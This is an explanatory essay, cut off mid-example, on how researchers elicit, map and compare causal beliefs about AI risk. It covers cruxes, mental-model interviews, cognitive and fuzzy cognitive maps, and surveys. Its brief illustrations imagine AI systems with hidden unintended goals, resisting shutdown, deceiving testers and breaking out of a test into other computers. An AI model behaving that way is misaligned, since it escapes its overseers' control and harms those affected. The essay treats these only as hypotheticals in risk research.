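# How researchers and policymakers differ in their causal beliefs about AI risk, and whether the real points of disagreement can be found

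## What is a mental model of AI risk, and what is a crux?

Researchers, officials and professional forecasters disagree widely about how dangerous artificial intelligence is. They often state their views as the probability that AI will cause human extinction, or some lesser disaster, before a certain date. These probabilities are easy to compare, but they leave out the reasoning behind them. A small body of research tries to recover that reasoning by asking people what they think would cause what, and which of those beliefs their conclusions depend on.

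Suppose Ruth and Tom each put the chance of an AI disaster this century at 10 per cent. Ruth fears misuse. She imagines someone with a grudge and a little laboratory training who uses an AI system to make a pathogen and releases it. Tom fears loss of control, where AI systems act outside effective human control. He imagines a company that trains a very capable system, fails to notice that its goals differ from the intended ones, and finds out too late to shut it down.

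They disagree, though, about what a government should do. Ruth wants companies to check who their users are and to keep the weights of the most capable models (the numbers needed to run them) off the internet. She also wants firms that synthesise DNA to screen their orders, a measure that doesn't involve AI. Tom thinks most of this would help little, because the system he fears could do its damage from inside the company that built it, before any customer logs in. He wants tests for deception and for resistance to shutdown, outside inspectors in the laboratories, and perhaps a limit on the largest training runs. They would both guard the weights against thieves. But Tom's favourite research, on making systems follow their operators' instructions faithfully, does little to address Ruth's concern, because the attacker she fears wants an obedient system.

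### Causal beliefs, mental models and premises

Ruth and Tom differ in their causal beliefs. A causal belief is a belief that one thing makes another more or less likely, for example that publishing a model's weights raises the chance of a biological attack, or that outside inspection lowers the chance that a company overlooks a dangerous system. People rarely hold such beliefs in isolation. *Mapping mental models in sustainability transitions* (van den Broek, Negro and Hekkert, 2024) describes a mental model as a connected set of causal beliefs that a person runs through mentally to infer what will happen in a given situation.

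A person can run a mental model to predict what a change will do. When Ruth hears that a cheap laboratory robot has arrived, she can run hers and predict that attacks will become easier. The same news barely changes Tom's estimate.

Mental models simplify, so they leave things out and can contradict the science. Education, experience, culture and laws shape them, as do a person's job and stake in the outcome. For example, where regulations forbid farmers to use toxic pesticides, van den Broek and colleagues expect people's ideas of good farming to reflect the harm those chemicals do. Mental models are hard to correct because people tend to accept information that fits the model they have and may reject information that conflicts with it.

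Not everyone uses the term "mental model" this way. Doyle and Ford complained in *Mental Models Concepts for System Dynamics Research* that their own field, which simulates feedback in organisations and economies, had no agreed definition of it. Psychologists of reasoning often use the term more narrowly. In the sense given in the explainer *What are mental models?*, each model represents only one possibility, so it cannot be treated as a probability distribution. The looser sense suits AI risk better, because someone who gives a 10 per cent chance of disaster has several possible futures in mind.

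A premise is a claim a person uses to reach a conclusion, whether or not they state it. Ruth would state that AI systems are getting better at biology and that some people want to cause mass death, but she might never mention another premise, that amateurs mainly lack written or spoken advice. If they mainly lack hands-on skill, which takes years in a laboratory to learn, her argument is much weaker, and a critic who attacked only her stated premises would miss this.

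Premises also differ in how much they affect a conclusion. Ruth believes that organised terrorist groups are interested in pathogens. If she learned that they aren't, her forecast would barely change, because a lone attacker worries her just as much. But if she learned that amateurs with the best AI help still fail in the laboratory, her forecast might fall from 10 per cent to 1. Her belief that such amateurs could succeed is a crux, which is a belief or future event that would substantially change a person's conclusion if it turned out differently. A crux is always relative to a particular conclusion. If Ruth thinks that even a 1 per cent risk justifies screening DNA orders, the laboratory result would change her forecast but not her support for screening.

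### From double crux to forecasting questions

The technical use of "crux" in debates about AI owes much to double crux, an exercise that the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a Californian non-profit, taught at its workshops on reasoning. Sabien (2017) explained the exercise to the public in *Double crux*, posted on the discussion site LessWrong.

The method starts with a claim, A, that you believe and your partner believes is false. Together you look for another claim, B, on which you also disagree. It must be a claim where you would give up A if you learned that B was false, and your partner would accept A if they learned that B was true. In the essay's example, A is that middle-school pupils should wear uniforms, and the candidate for B is that uniforms blur class distinctions by making it harder for rich and poor pupils to judge one another by their clothes. Finding B doesn't settle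 whether pupils should wear uniforms, but you both now accept that if B then A, and if not B then not A. CFAR counts this as real progress because you have come to share a causal belief. The next step is to find out whether B is true. If B is still too vague to investigate, you start again from B and look for a C.

Under the instructions, participants first define their terms, replacing vague ones with numbers or specific test cases before they argue. Some disagreements disappear at this step, which counts as a success. Participants then list their own cruxes separately, so that neither copies the other, and compare lists. CFAR acknowledged that its advice on how to search for cruxes was the weakest part of the method. It also recognized that some people have no single crux because their view rests on, say, eight considerations, any five of which would be enough to support it. Such cases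 are probably common, and they are a problem for anyone hoping to find a single belief that decides a dispute about AI.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Double crux* raised a different doubt, that the crux itself might contribute little to the exercise's benefits. Perhaps the exercise helps mainly because it gives people something to do other than try to win. If so, a good conversation about cruxes would be weak evidence that anyone had found one.

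Forecasting researchers borrowed the word "crux" and changed its meaning. The Forecasting Research Institute, an American organisation that studies how well people predict events, brought together people who disagreed about AI risk and asked them to look for cruxes. In the project that Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a crux is a forecasting question, usually one with an answer by 2030, whose answer would change a person's estimate of the probability of a much later catastrophe. The person doesn't have to abandon a belief outright. Participants give a conditional forecast, which is the probability of one event if another happens, and the researchers compare it with the participant's original estimate.

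Rosenberg and colleagues also weight the size of the change by how likely the event is. Suppose Tom's estimate would jump from 10 per cent to 90 per cent if he heard that an AI system had seized a country's power grid, but he thinks this has a one in a million chance of happening by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues call this a "red flag", though in ordinary talk about AI people might well call it a crux. They keep "crux" for questions whose answers they expect to matter, given the odds. This weighting makes it possible to measure cruxes numerically.

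Rosenberg and colleagues call a forecasting question a convergent crux if two people can expect to disagree less once they know the answer, and a divergent crux if they can expect to disagree more. Double crux excludes divergent cruxes because its two conditions guarantee that the answer moves both people to the same side.

The other change matters more for anyone interested in mental models, because a list of someone's forecasting cruxes doesn't necessarily show what that person thinks causes what. A double crux is supposed to expose a shared causal belief, but a forecasting crux can be just a symptom. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed experts about events that would raise or lower their estimates of extinction from AI, and drew the answers as branching diagrams. They did not require the links to be causal or ask whether the experts thought they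 were. For example, Tom might become far more worried if a laboratory had to destroy one of its own systems in a hurry, because he thinks this would reveal that dangerous systems exist, not because he thinks destroying it would cause a catastrophe.

### Five things people can differ on

Two people who reach different conclusions about AI may disagree about present facts, forecasts, causes, definitions or values, and each kind of disagreement calls for a different remedy.

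| Difference in | Example | What could narrow it |
|---|---|---|
| Present facts | Can today's best model guide an amateur through making a virus? | Tests and records that both sides can inspect |
| Forecasts | Will a company publish the weights of such a model by 2030? | Past trends and forecasters' track records, then the event itself |
| Causes | Would publishing the weights make an attack more likely? | Experiments, comparable past cases, and a step-by-step account of the mechanism |
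| Definitions | Is an attack that kills a million people an "AI disaster"? | Agreement on wording before anyone gives a number |
| Values | How much medical progress is worth giving up to make extinction less likely? | Discussion of the trade-off and of who bears its costs; failing that, a compromise or a vote |

In practice the five overlap. Most forecasts about AI rest on causal beliefs, which are hard to test directly because nobody can observe the same period both with and without a given policy. Values also shape definitions. For example, counting only extinction as a catastrophe involves a judgment about what matters most.

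People with the same beliefs about AI risk can give different estimates because they are using different definitions. Two studies from the same institute asked about different outcomes. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg and colleagues, asked about "existential catastrophe", defined as either human extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below one million, or the world's yearly output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years. *Conditional Trees*, by McCaslin and colleagues, asked about extinction, defined as the population falling below 5,000 at any time before 2100 with AI as a proximate cause. A disaster that left 200,000 people alive, whose descendants never recovered, would count as an existential catastrophe but not as extinction. One person could therefore give different estimates in the two studies and still be consistent.

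The search for cruxes works least well for disagreements about values. CFAR lists several requirements for double crux, including a conviction that almost any well-defined question has a true answer, even if nobody can find it. Ruth and Tom can take that attitude towards questions about viruses and model weights. But they might agree on every fact and still disagree about whether a small risk to unborn generations outweighs a large benefit to people who are ill now.

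### The communities

Most of the opinions that researchers have compared come from six groups. Machine-learning researchers build and study systems that learn from data, in universities and companies, and most of them do not focus on the dangers. AI safety researchers study how advanced systems might cause severe harm and how to prevent it. Many entered the field because they already thought the risk was large, so their average estimate partly reflects who joins the field, as well as what they have learned. AI ethics researchers, who often come from law or the social sciences, tend to start from harms that existing systems do to identifiable people, such as discrimination, surveillance and machine decisions that people have no way to appeal.

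Policy researchers at think tanks and universities study what governments could do about AI risk and write proposals, but they cannot enact them. Here, "policymaker" means only elected or appointed officials and government staff, who have that power or work for people who do. Most policymakers also handle many other subjects, and a legislator may know about AI mainly from a short briefing.

Unlike the other groups, superforecasters qualify through their forecasting record, regardless of what they know about AI. They are generalists who have been unusually accurate in forecasting tournaments, mostly on political and economic questions that resolve within a year or two. The company Good Judgment awards the official title, but researchers use the word a little more loosely. One of the eight superforecasters in *Conditional Trees* didn't have the title but had a comparable record.

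These groups overlap. A machine-learning professor may do safety research and advise a ministry in the same week, and "AI expert" can mean almost any of these people. McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts, 13 of whom had worked directly on AI risk, so they are a poor sample of machine-learning researchers in general. Belonging to a group also doesn't determine what a person believes. Van den Broek and colleagues point to research that found different mental models within a single group as well as between groups.

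### Why officials' beliefs matter

The case for studying what officials believe predates the worry about AI. In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, the political scientist Jervis (1976) distinguished the world as a decision-maker sees it from the world in which the policy will take effect. People choose based on the world they see, but Jervis thought this was not enough to justify studying their beliefs. If every leader would respond to a situation in the same way, a scholar could predict policy from the situation alone. Another scholar had compared this to a house on fire, where everyone runs for the exits and nobody needs to analyse their individual decisions. Jervis replied that if leaders faced a situation that compelling, they would not hesitate and their advisers would not argue.

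Jervis treated it as an empirical question whether important policy differences stem from differences in how decision-makers perceive their surroundings, and his book concludes that they do. He used "perception" broadly. In *War and Misperception*, Jervis (1988) included miscalculated consequences and mistaken ideas of how others will react, both of which are causal beliefs.

Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor was based on a mental model that was right about the immediate response but wrong about the consequences that would follow. According to Jervis in *Deterrence and Perception*, Japan's leaders had no doubt that the United States would fight. Many of them expected it to fight a limited war, fail to win at that level, and accept a settlement that left Japan in control of East Asia.

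The foreword to *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of people who work in national security, applies similar reasoning to AI. In it, Jack Shanahan, a retired American general, and Philip Reiner, who heads the Institute for Security and Technology, write that what decision-makers believe AI can do "matters as much as a model's abilities". An official who overrates a system may rely on it where it fails, and one who underrates it may fail to address a threat. Causal beliefs matter too, because they affect how officials respond. Suppose an AI agent breaks out of a test and into another company's computers. An official who thinks like Ruth sees a tool that criminals will want and tightens access to it. One who thinks like Tom sees a system that its makers could not contain, and asks whether they should be training a stronger one.

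Beliefs explain only part of what governments do. Existing rules limit an official's choices, and van den Broek and colleagues add that some people's mental models count for more than others' because of the positions they hold. Jervis, in *Psychology and Security*, wrote that he had come to see a larger role for ideology and emotion than he had in his early work. He also held that domestic politics can drive foreign policy, and warned that the beliefs leaders profess are often rationalisations. For example, he argued that before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, members of the American government felt a strong sense of threat and adjusted their estimates of the occupation's cost to fit the policy they already favoured. A legislator who wants a data centre in her district could similarly come to believe that AI is safe, and she would sincerely give an interviewer a causal argument for that belief.

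## How are a person's causal beliefs elicited and drawn as a map?

A researcher cannot work out Ruth's mental model from her forecast of 10 per cent, and has to ask her about it, or go through what she has said and written, and then draw the result. Elicitation is a planned procedure for getting people to state their beliefs. The drawing is called a causal map, or cognitive map. Its points are factors, and each arrow stands for a belief that one factor influences another. Powell, Copestake and Remnant (2023), in *Causal mapping for evaluators*, distinguish how things influence one another from how people think they do, and a map of Ruth's beliefs shows only the second.

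Methods differ mainly in how much of the map the researcher supplies. An interviewer can let Ruth choose the factors herself, but this is slow and produces a map that is hard to compare with others. A questionnaire with a fixed list of factors is quick and makes comparison easy, but it may lead her to include factors she wouldn't have thought of herself.

### Household radon and the mental models approach

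The most fully worked-out method is the mental models approach, which Granger Morgan, Baruch Fischhoff, Ann Bostrom and Cynthia Atman developed at Carnegie Mellon University through research on how to tell the public about hazards. *Risk Communication* sets out the steps, from a diagram of what experts know to a message tested on its readers. One of its examples is radon, a radioactive gas that seeps out of the ground into houses and can cause lung cancer.

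They were reacting against common practice. *Our Mental Models Approach* (2001), a chapter of the book, criticizes communicators for usually asking technical experts what the public should hear, then passing the draft around the office for approval, without checking what readers already believe. When the message fails, the communicators may conclude that the public is stupid or hysterical.

The approach starts with an influence diagram, a causal map that shows which factors affect an outcome and which decisions could change those factors. The diagram is usually built from expert knowledge. A simple one for radon would run from gas in the soil, through cracks in the basement, to the concentration indoors, the dose to the lungs and lung cancer. It would also show a householder's options, such as testing the air, sealing the cracks or ventilating the space under the floor. Experts can build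 the diagram by following the hazard from its source to the harm, or by listing all the relevant factors and then working out how they connect. *How Dutch orthopedic healthcare professionals perceive antibiotic resistance* describes a study that combined both methods.

The next step is an open interview. *Public Perception, Understanding, and Values* (Morgan, 1997) describes an interviewer who says "Tell me about radon" and lets the person talk. If the person mentions the basement, the interviewer asks to hear more about it. The interviewer waits until the person has nothing left to add before supplying a little information and going through exposure and health effects.

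The team first sent engineering graduate students with tape recorders to interview their friends about radon. Within minutes, most of the friends had realised that the student knew a lot about the subject and had started asking the questions themselves. The team then hired a public health nurse and trained the nurse only to repeat back what the person had said and ask for more. An AI researcher who interviews a legislator should also expect to be questioned.

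Starting with a questionnaire would be cheaper, but people pick up ideas from the questions. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) commissioned a survey that gave people a long list of alarming-sounding hazards, and they feared hazardous waste sites most. A later survey asked people to write down whatever risks they could think of. In the pilot, they named losing their jobs, love affairs going wrong and eternal damnation, so the researchers narrowed the question to health, safety and the environment. Even then, the answers were very different from those in the EPA's survey.

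Coders then compare each interview with the expert diagram. If a householder says that radon comes up through the basement, the coder ticks the arrow from the soil to the house. If the householder adds that the gas soaks permanently into the walls, which isn't in the diagram, the coder adds a new point. If the householder never mentions ventilation, the coder records a gap. *Differences in comprehending and acting on pandemic health risk information* describes the same procedure with interviews about Covid-19, where the expert model came from a public health institute's web pages.

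Many of the errors coders find are about which causes matter most. In *Risk Perceptions*, Ann Bostrom gives the example of people who blame household radon mainly on industrial or mining waste, when the main source for most people is gas from the soil. Such errors can lead people to support measures that don't work. For example, some people interviewed about climate change thought that getting rid of spray cans would do a lot to reduce global warming.

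Interviews show which beliefs exist, but not how common they are. Morgan found that few new ideas turn up after about 20 interviews if the researchers have defined their audience reasonably well. In an early interview about power lines, one person said that radiation leaks out of nuclear plants, travels along the lines and leaks onto people. The team thought it had a serious problem until later studies showed that this was not a common view. Researchers therefore follow the interviews by giving a much larger sample a questionnaire about the beliefs that came up.

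For radon, the questionnaire showed that about a third of Americans falsely believed that radon contaminates a house permanently and that nothing can be done about it. Morgan considers this a plausible inference because people had heard about long-lived nuclear waste and lingering pesticides, and nobody had told them that radon's decay products break down quickly.

The EPA did not know about this belief when it mailed its first brochure, which told householders to measure their radon. Someone who thinks the contamination is permanent has good reason to ignore that advice, because they would see no way to fix a bad result and would face a moral problem when they sold the house. Permanence was a crux for these householders, since learning that radon can be removed would change their decision about testing. After Morgan's team briefed the agency, the EPA produced a much better second brochure.

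A brochure cannot correct every mistake found in interviews. Ideally, its designers would calculate how many people would decide differently if they knew each missing fact, and put the facts that would change the most decisions first. They then test the draft on readers and revise it. In *Designing Risk Communications* (1994), Atman, Bostrom and colleagues used this approach to design two radon brochures. In a companion paper, *Evaluating Risk Communications* (1994), the same team compared three brochures by asking readers to think aloud, solve problems and take a true-false test that let them express uncertainty.

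Testing matters because even specialists are bad at predicting how people will react. Three leading experts in risk communication wrote a manual for chemical plant managers, with 14 sample texts illustrating good and bad ways to compare risks. When Morgan's colleagues showed the texts to several groups of Americans, they found no correlation between the manual's ratings and the public's. Kara Morgan and Baruch Fischhoff (2023) wrote that communicators cannot know how well a message works until they check how people interpret it.

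### Signed arrows from speeches and minutes

Researchers can rarely interview heads of government at length, and they cannot interview people who have died. *Structure of decision* (Axelrod, 1976) presents a way to draw causal maps from documents instead. One chapter applies it to the British Eastern Committee, which debated policy towards Persia in 1918.

A coder goes through the text and picks out every statement that links a cause to an effect. The causes tend to be policy options, and the effects tend to be goals. The coder draws each link as an arrow, with a plus sign if the speaker thinks the cause increases the effect and a minus sign if the speaker thinks it reduces the effect. The coder then merges statements that have the same cause and effect, and joins the arrows into one map. The book prints its coding rules in full so that others can repeat the procedure. Its contributors checked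 how reliably coders applied the rules and got satisfactory results.

Take an invented minister who gives a speech about whether companies should publish the weights of their AI models. It contains six causal statements about five factors. (The strengths in the last column are invented too, and come into use a little later.)

| Statement in the speech | Arrow | Sign | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
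| Universities can study a model once its weights are public | Published weights → outside research | + | 0.4 |
| Outside research uncovers faults that the makers missed | Outside research → undetected faults | − | −0.5 |
| Undetected faults get people killed | Undetected faults → deadly incidents | + | 0.4 |
| Criminals can download public weights too | Published weights → criminal use | + | 0.6 |
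| Criminals will use them to attack hospitals | Criminal use → deadly incidents | + | 0.7 |
| After a deadly incident, companies stop publishing | Deadly incidents → published weights | − | −0.8 |

A researcher finds the effect of one factor on another further along a path by multiplying the signs of the links between them. The effect is positive if the path has an even number of minus signs and negative if it has an odd number. For example, the path from published weights to deadly incidents through outside research has the signs plus, minus and plus, so the effect is negative. More publication means more research, which means fewer undetected faults and so fewer deaths. The path through criminal use has two plus signs, so the effect is positive.

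When every path from a policy to an outcome has the same sign, the policy's total effect has that sign too. Here the two paths have opposite signs, so the signs alone don't determine the total effect, and the minister could be for or against publication.

When the total effect is clear, a researcher can check whether leaders act on their stated beliefs by seeing whether they choose the option with a positive total effect on what they value. This check is less useful when several options have positive effects, because a positive sign doesn't show which is best. One chapter of Axelrod's book also tried using maps to predict. Experts drew a map for a hypothetical crisis before Syria intervened in Jordan in 1970, and it was strikingly similar to the one they later drew for the real event.

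Maps drawn from documents leave out a lot. They show that the minister believes criminals will attack hospitals, but not what evidence she has for it. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026), which uses language models to extract arguments from podcast interviews, points out that a researcher with only a text can't question the speaker about a hidden assumption, as a facilitator could. It also cites critics who think cognitive maps neglect the emotional reactions that commit people to a course of action.

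### Strengths and feedback

The minister's last statement closes a loop in which publication leads to criminal use, criminal use leads to deadly incidents, and the incidents make companies publish less. A fuzzy cognitive map can show how such a loop develops over time, which multiplying signs along a path doesn't do. Kosko introduced the idea in the 1980s and based the first published example on a newspaper article by Henry Kissinger about peace in the Middle East.

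Osoba and Kosko (2019) explain in *Beyond DAGs* that each arrow in these maps has a strength between −1 and 1, and each factor has a value between 0 and 1. "Fuzzy" means that things can be true to a degree. A value of 0.65 for deadly incidents means that such incidents are happening to a fairly high degree, not that there is a 65 per cent chance of one.

The map moves forward in steps. At each step, every factor takes a new value according to this rule:

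*C*ⱼ(*t* + 1) = Φ( Σᵢ *C*ᵢ(*t*) × *e*ᵢⱼ + *I*ⱼ )

*C*ᵢ(*t*) is the current value of factor *i*, and *e*ᵢⱼ is the strength of the arrow from *i* to *j*. To update factor *j*, the researcher multiplies the value of each factor that has an arrow into *j* by the strength of that arrow, then adds the results. *I*ⱼ is any influence from outside the map. The function Φ turns the total into a new value between 0 and 1. The simplest version sets the factor to 1 if the total is above zero and to 0 otherwise. A common smoother version is Φ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns a total of zero into 0.5.

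Suppose a researcher wants to know what the minister's beliefs imply if companies publish their weights freely. The researcher holds "published weights" at 1, which Osoba and Kosko call clamping, and starts the other four factors at 0.5. With the smoother function, one step gives:

| Factor | Total of incoming influences | New value |
|---|---|---|
| Outside research | 1 × 0.4 = 0.4 | 0.60 |
| Undetected faults | 0.5 × −0.5 = −0.25 | 0.44 |
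| Criminal use | 1 × 0.6 = 0.6 | 0.65 |
| Deadly incidents | (0.5 × 0.4) + (0.5 × 0.7) = 0.55 | 0.63 |

All the factors update at the same time, so deadly incidents don't yet reflect the extra research or the extra crime. After two more steps, deadly incidents settle at 0.65, compared with 0.63 if the researcher holds publication at 0. With these invented strengths, the minister's beliefs imply that publishing makes deadly incidents slightly worse, which the researcher could not have concluded from the signs alone. If the researcher stops holding publication at 1, feedback from deadly incidents lowers it to 0.37 at the next step.

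Some maps repeat a cycle forever instead of settling. In one of Osoba and Kosko's examples, where each factor is either on or off, a shark appears, the dolphins bunch together and flee, they tire, they rest, and the resting dolphins attract a shark again. A user can read the cycle as a prediction, but the cycles in larger maps can be long and hard to interpret.

Experts often find it hard to put a number on the strength of a causal influence, and the same expert may give different numbers on different days. They agree much more readily on signs. Osoba and Kosko therefore see a case for asking many experts only for the signs and averaging their maps. If the experts are roughly a random sample, the average approaches that of the population they come from as more of them are asked.

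Averaging people's maps helps to build one good model of a subject, but it is a bad way to study disagreement. If half the experts think publishing weights makes deaths more likely and half think it makes them less likely, the average arrow is zero, just as it would be if nobody saw any connection. Osoba and Kosko mention that each factor can be paired with its opposite, such as government stability with government instability. All arrows are then positive and opposing ones no longer cancel, but the number of factors doubles.

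### Closed questions about causes

Interviews and document coding are too slow for a national sample, so one alternative is to let people draw their own maps on a screen. Van den Broek and colleagues recommend drawing tasks because these show both the direction and the strength of the links people see, and they point to M-Tool, software that makes it easier to compare different groups' maps. Such links can matter for policy. *Evaluating the Application of the Mental Model Mapping Tool (M-Tool)* cites a study in which people's beliefs about the cause of climate change predicted which policy they preferred for limiting it.

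Researchers can also ask about one link at a time. *Mental models of climate policy among the public* (Martin, Shier and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,200 people in Ireland about climate change, climate policy, economic growth, and health and wellbeing. Each of these four elements could affect the other three, so there are 12 possible arrows. For each pair, participants could answer that one element increases or decreases the other, that it has no effect, that it has an effect but they aren't sure what it is, or that they don't know. They first practised on a question about oversleeping and setting an alarm.

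Participants then saw a diagram of their own answers and could correct it. On average, they rated how closely the diagram matched their thinking at 5.4 out of 7, and they were equally confident in their answers. Participants reported 4.9 effects on average, and 97 per cent reported at least one.

But they agreed on very little. The only effect that a majority believed in was that economic growth improves wellbeing (55 per cent). They were most divided on how climate policy affects growth. 32 per cent saw no effect, 27 per cent thought policy reduces growth, 16 per cent thought it increases growth, and the rest were unsure or didn't know.

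Martin and colleagues also drew an average map by scoring each increase as 1, each decrease as −1 and each "no effect" as 0. As they point out, an average near zero can mean that most people see no effect or that people disagree about whether the effect is an increase or a decrease. The average map also doesn't represent any particular person's beliefs.

They also checked whether people fell into camps, such as a green one and a sceptical one, that each shared a whole set of causal beliefs. They ran a cluster analysis, which groups people with similar answers, on all 12 effects and then on the four they thought most important. Neither analysis found stable groups. With the four effects, even shuffling the order of the participants changed the largest groups.

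The method might have found nothing because it was too weak, so they tested it on altered data. They created two camps of 500 people each by giving each of a person's four answers a 50 per cent chance of being changed to match their camp's. The analysis then found both camps every time, which makes the original result more convincing, at least for that sample and those questions. Researchers have also studied politicians' views of AI with latent class analysis, a statistical method that groups people by their pattern of answers across many questions.

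The Irish result suggests that the public may not divide neatly into camps over AI. It is weaker evidence about researchers and officials, who spend years arguing with one another and might have more settled sets of beliefs.

The format has its own weaknesses. Some participants may have ticked "no effect" to avoid looking ignorant. Others may have formed a belief only when asked, and their confidence in it afterwards would not show that they held it before. Martin and colleagues acknowledge that they have no evidence that people use these models when reacting to a policy, let alone when voting. The number of questions also grows quickly with the number of factors. Ten factors would have 90 possible arrows, and a serious map of AI risk could easily need more than ten factors.

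### Maps of the AI debate itself

The best-known causal maps in AI safety come from participants who tried to map the whole debate at once. Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah published the first influential one in 2019 in *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, where safety researchers discuss their work. They wanted to help researchers identify their disagreements.

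Most of the points in their diagram are disputed hypotheses, written as questions. One is whether companies have an incentive to build advanced AI as a single agent that pursues goals, or whether a collection of narrower services would work as well. Others are whether progress will come in a sudden jump and whether training can produce a system with goals its makers did not choose. Arrows lead from the answers to further questions, and on to possible disasters and lines of research, so people who answer the question about agents differently arrive at different worries.

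Cottier and Shah warned that the arrows in their diagram stand for evidence or loose relations rather than strict logical implications, and that readers might disagree with the reasoning attached to them. They left out premises that seemed important but uncontroversial within the AI safety community, such as the claim that a highly intelligent system can have almost any goal. Critics outside that community dispute this claim, so the diagram is a better guide to arguments among safety researchers than to their arguments with everyone else.

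Clarke, Cottier and colleagues (2022) built on the diagram in the Modeling Transformative AI Risks project. They reviewed the literature, consulted experts and created a software model with linked parts. The model begins with analogies and general beliefs about AI, then covers how very capable systems might arrive, how fast they might improve and whether they might acquire goals of their own. Later parts cover how safety research could help and how people might lose control. Users can enter probabilities and see what they imply. The 2022 report focused on how the questions relate to each other rather than on collecting estimates from many experts.

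Both of these combine arguments from many people rather than mapping one person's mental model, and no one person necessarily holds all the beliefs in them. That makes them useful as lists of factors to ask about, but they can't show which arrows a given researcher or official accepts, or how often people who accept one arrow also accept another.

Later work has moved towards smaller models and individual people. In 2023, Sammy Martin, Lonnie Chrisman and Aryeh Englander turned a single argument, Joseph Carlsmith's case that power-seeking AI could cause an existential catastrophe, into an interactive model that let readers test their own assumptions. In 2024, McCaslin and colleagues interviewed individual experts to draw the branching diagrams in *Conditional Trees*. Koçak and colleagues returned to recorded speech and, like Axelrod, studied causal statements, but they used language models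 instead of human coders.

### From radon to AI

*The 'Mental Models' Methodology for Developing Communications* (Mayer and Bruine de Bruin, 2014) discusses how to adapt the mental models approach to public decisions about emerging technologies. The approach is difficult to apply to AI risk because it compares people's beliefs with an expert diagram, and AI experts don't agree on one.

Experts agreed on how radon gets into houses and how it harms people, so a coder could reasonably treat anything in their diagram that a householder didn't mention as a gap, and anything the householder said that contradicted it as a mistake. AI researchers disagree about the risks, so the choice of who draws the diagram would decide before the first interview whose beliefs count as mistaken. If safety researchers who think like Tom drew it, with unintended goals at its centre, a machine-learning researcher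 who thinks that talk of goals is confused, and never mentions them, would appear to have a gap in her knowledge. If she drew it instead, Tom's main fear would appear as a misconception, much like the belief that radon never leaves a house.

Experts also disagree about older hazards. Bostrom cites research in which life scientists judged nuclear power and radioactive waste to be riskier than other scientists did, and university scientists saw more risk than those who worked as business consultants. She warns that misconceptions can be hard to tell from disagreements. For example, some people say they can feel the electric and magnetic fields under a power line. Very strong fields can cause physical sensations, so this might look like a disagreement about circumstances. But people almost never encounter such strong fields in daily life, so Bostrom thinks it is probably a misconception. Anyone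 with the right instrument can measure the field under a power line, but much of the argument about AI concerns systems that nobody has built yet.

Some beliefs about AI are still plainly wrong. If an official thinks a company can recall a model's weights after thousands of people have downloaded them, the coder should record that as a mistake. The coder should do the same when an AI professor is wrong about what an existing law requires. Where the evidence doesn't settle a question, the coder should record what each person believes without marking it right or wrong.

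The most practical way to do this is to treat every community's map alike. Researchers could open every interview with the same question, pool the factors that any group mentions, and code each interview against the pooled list. A gap would mean only that one group doesn't mention something that another does. Ruth's map would lack the unintended goals on Tom's, and Tom's would lack the laboratory skills that amateurs need to make a pathogen, but neither gap would count as ignorance. Van den Broek and colleagues recommend comparing groups in this way to find the beliefs they share and the differences that make it harder to work together.

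Pooling also creates problems, because someone has to choose the words. "Loss of control" is a safety researcher's phrase. An AI ethics researcher might take it to include a welfare office whose staff can no longer explain or overturn a computer's decisions. If the coder merges the two meanings, the groups will seem to agree more than they do, but separating them may hide a real similarity. Testing the wording on readers, as the radon team did, helps here, and so does the Irish practice of letting people see and correct their own maps.

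Studying several communities also takes more interviews. If about 20 are enough for one well-defined audience, six communities would need about 120, and many of the people in them are hard to reach. The Dutch researchers who studied antibiotic resistance replaced interviews with questionnaires, one of them open-ended, because healthcare professionals had little time. Researchers who study senior officials may have to do the same, and they would lose the chance to ask what someone meant.

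## How are two maps compared, and how is a crux measured?

Once two maps use the same list of factors, a researcher can compare them directly. One person may mention a factor that the other leaves out, or draw an arrow that the other doesn't, or both may draw the same arrow but give it opposite signs.

The invented minister, whose speech about model weights gave six arrows, has an adviser who accepts five of them. On the sixth, she thinks a deadly incident makes companies publish fewer weights, but he thinks it makes them publish more, so that outsiders can look for the fault. He also adds a factor she never mentions, hospital defences. He thinks public weights strengthen these defences and that the defences prevent deaths.

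The simplest measure of distance scores each possible arrow as 1 if a person sees a positive influence, −1 if they see a negative one and 0 if they draw no arrow. It then adds up the differences between the two people's scores. The reversed arrow counts 2 and the adviser's two new arrows count 1 each, so the maps are 4 apart. Six factors allow 30 arrows, so two people who disagreed about the sign of every one would be 60 apart. The minister and her adviser look almost identical on that scale, mostly because neither of them drew 22 of the arrows. They agree on five of the eight that at least one of them drew.

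Distance also doesn't measure how much each arrow matters to the conclusion. Suppose two of the minister's colleagues each leave out one of her arrows, so both their maps are at a distance of 1 from hers. One leaves out the arrow from deadly incidents back to publication, and still agrees with her that publishing weights costs lives on balance. The other leaves out the arrow from criminal use to deadly incidents, because he thinks criminals can already attack hospitals as easily as they like. The only path left on his map runs through outside research, so he concludes that publishing saves lives.

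The distance also depends on how much detail each person draws. Two people may agree that published weights lead to deadly incidents through criminal use. If one draws a single arrow from published weights to deadly incidents and the other draws two arrows, with criminal use in between, their maps are 3 apart because they share no arrows. A missing arrow is also ambiguous, since the person may reject the link or may never have thought about it. The Irish survey avoided this ambiguity by asking about every link. A simple distance is therefore good for sorting many maps into rough groups, but poor at finding the belief that divides two people.

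### Splitting a gap along one chain

Probabilities make it easier to see which step matters. Suppose Anna and Ben both divide the path to catastrophe into three steps: companies build very capable AI systems, people lose control of one, and the loss of control ends in catastrophe. They each give a probability for every step, assuming the earlier ones have happened. Anna's answers are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, which multiply to 0.27. Ben's are 0.9, 0.1 and 0.3, which multiply to 0.027.

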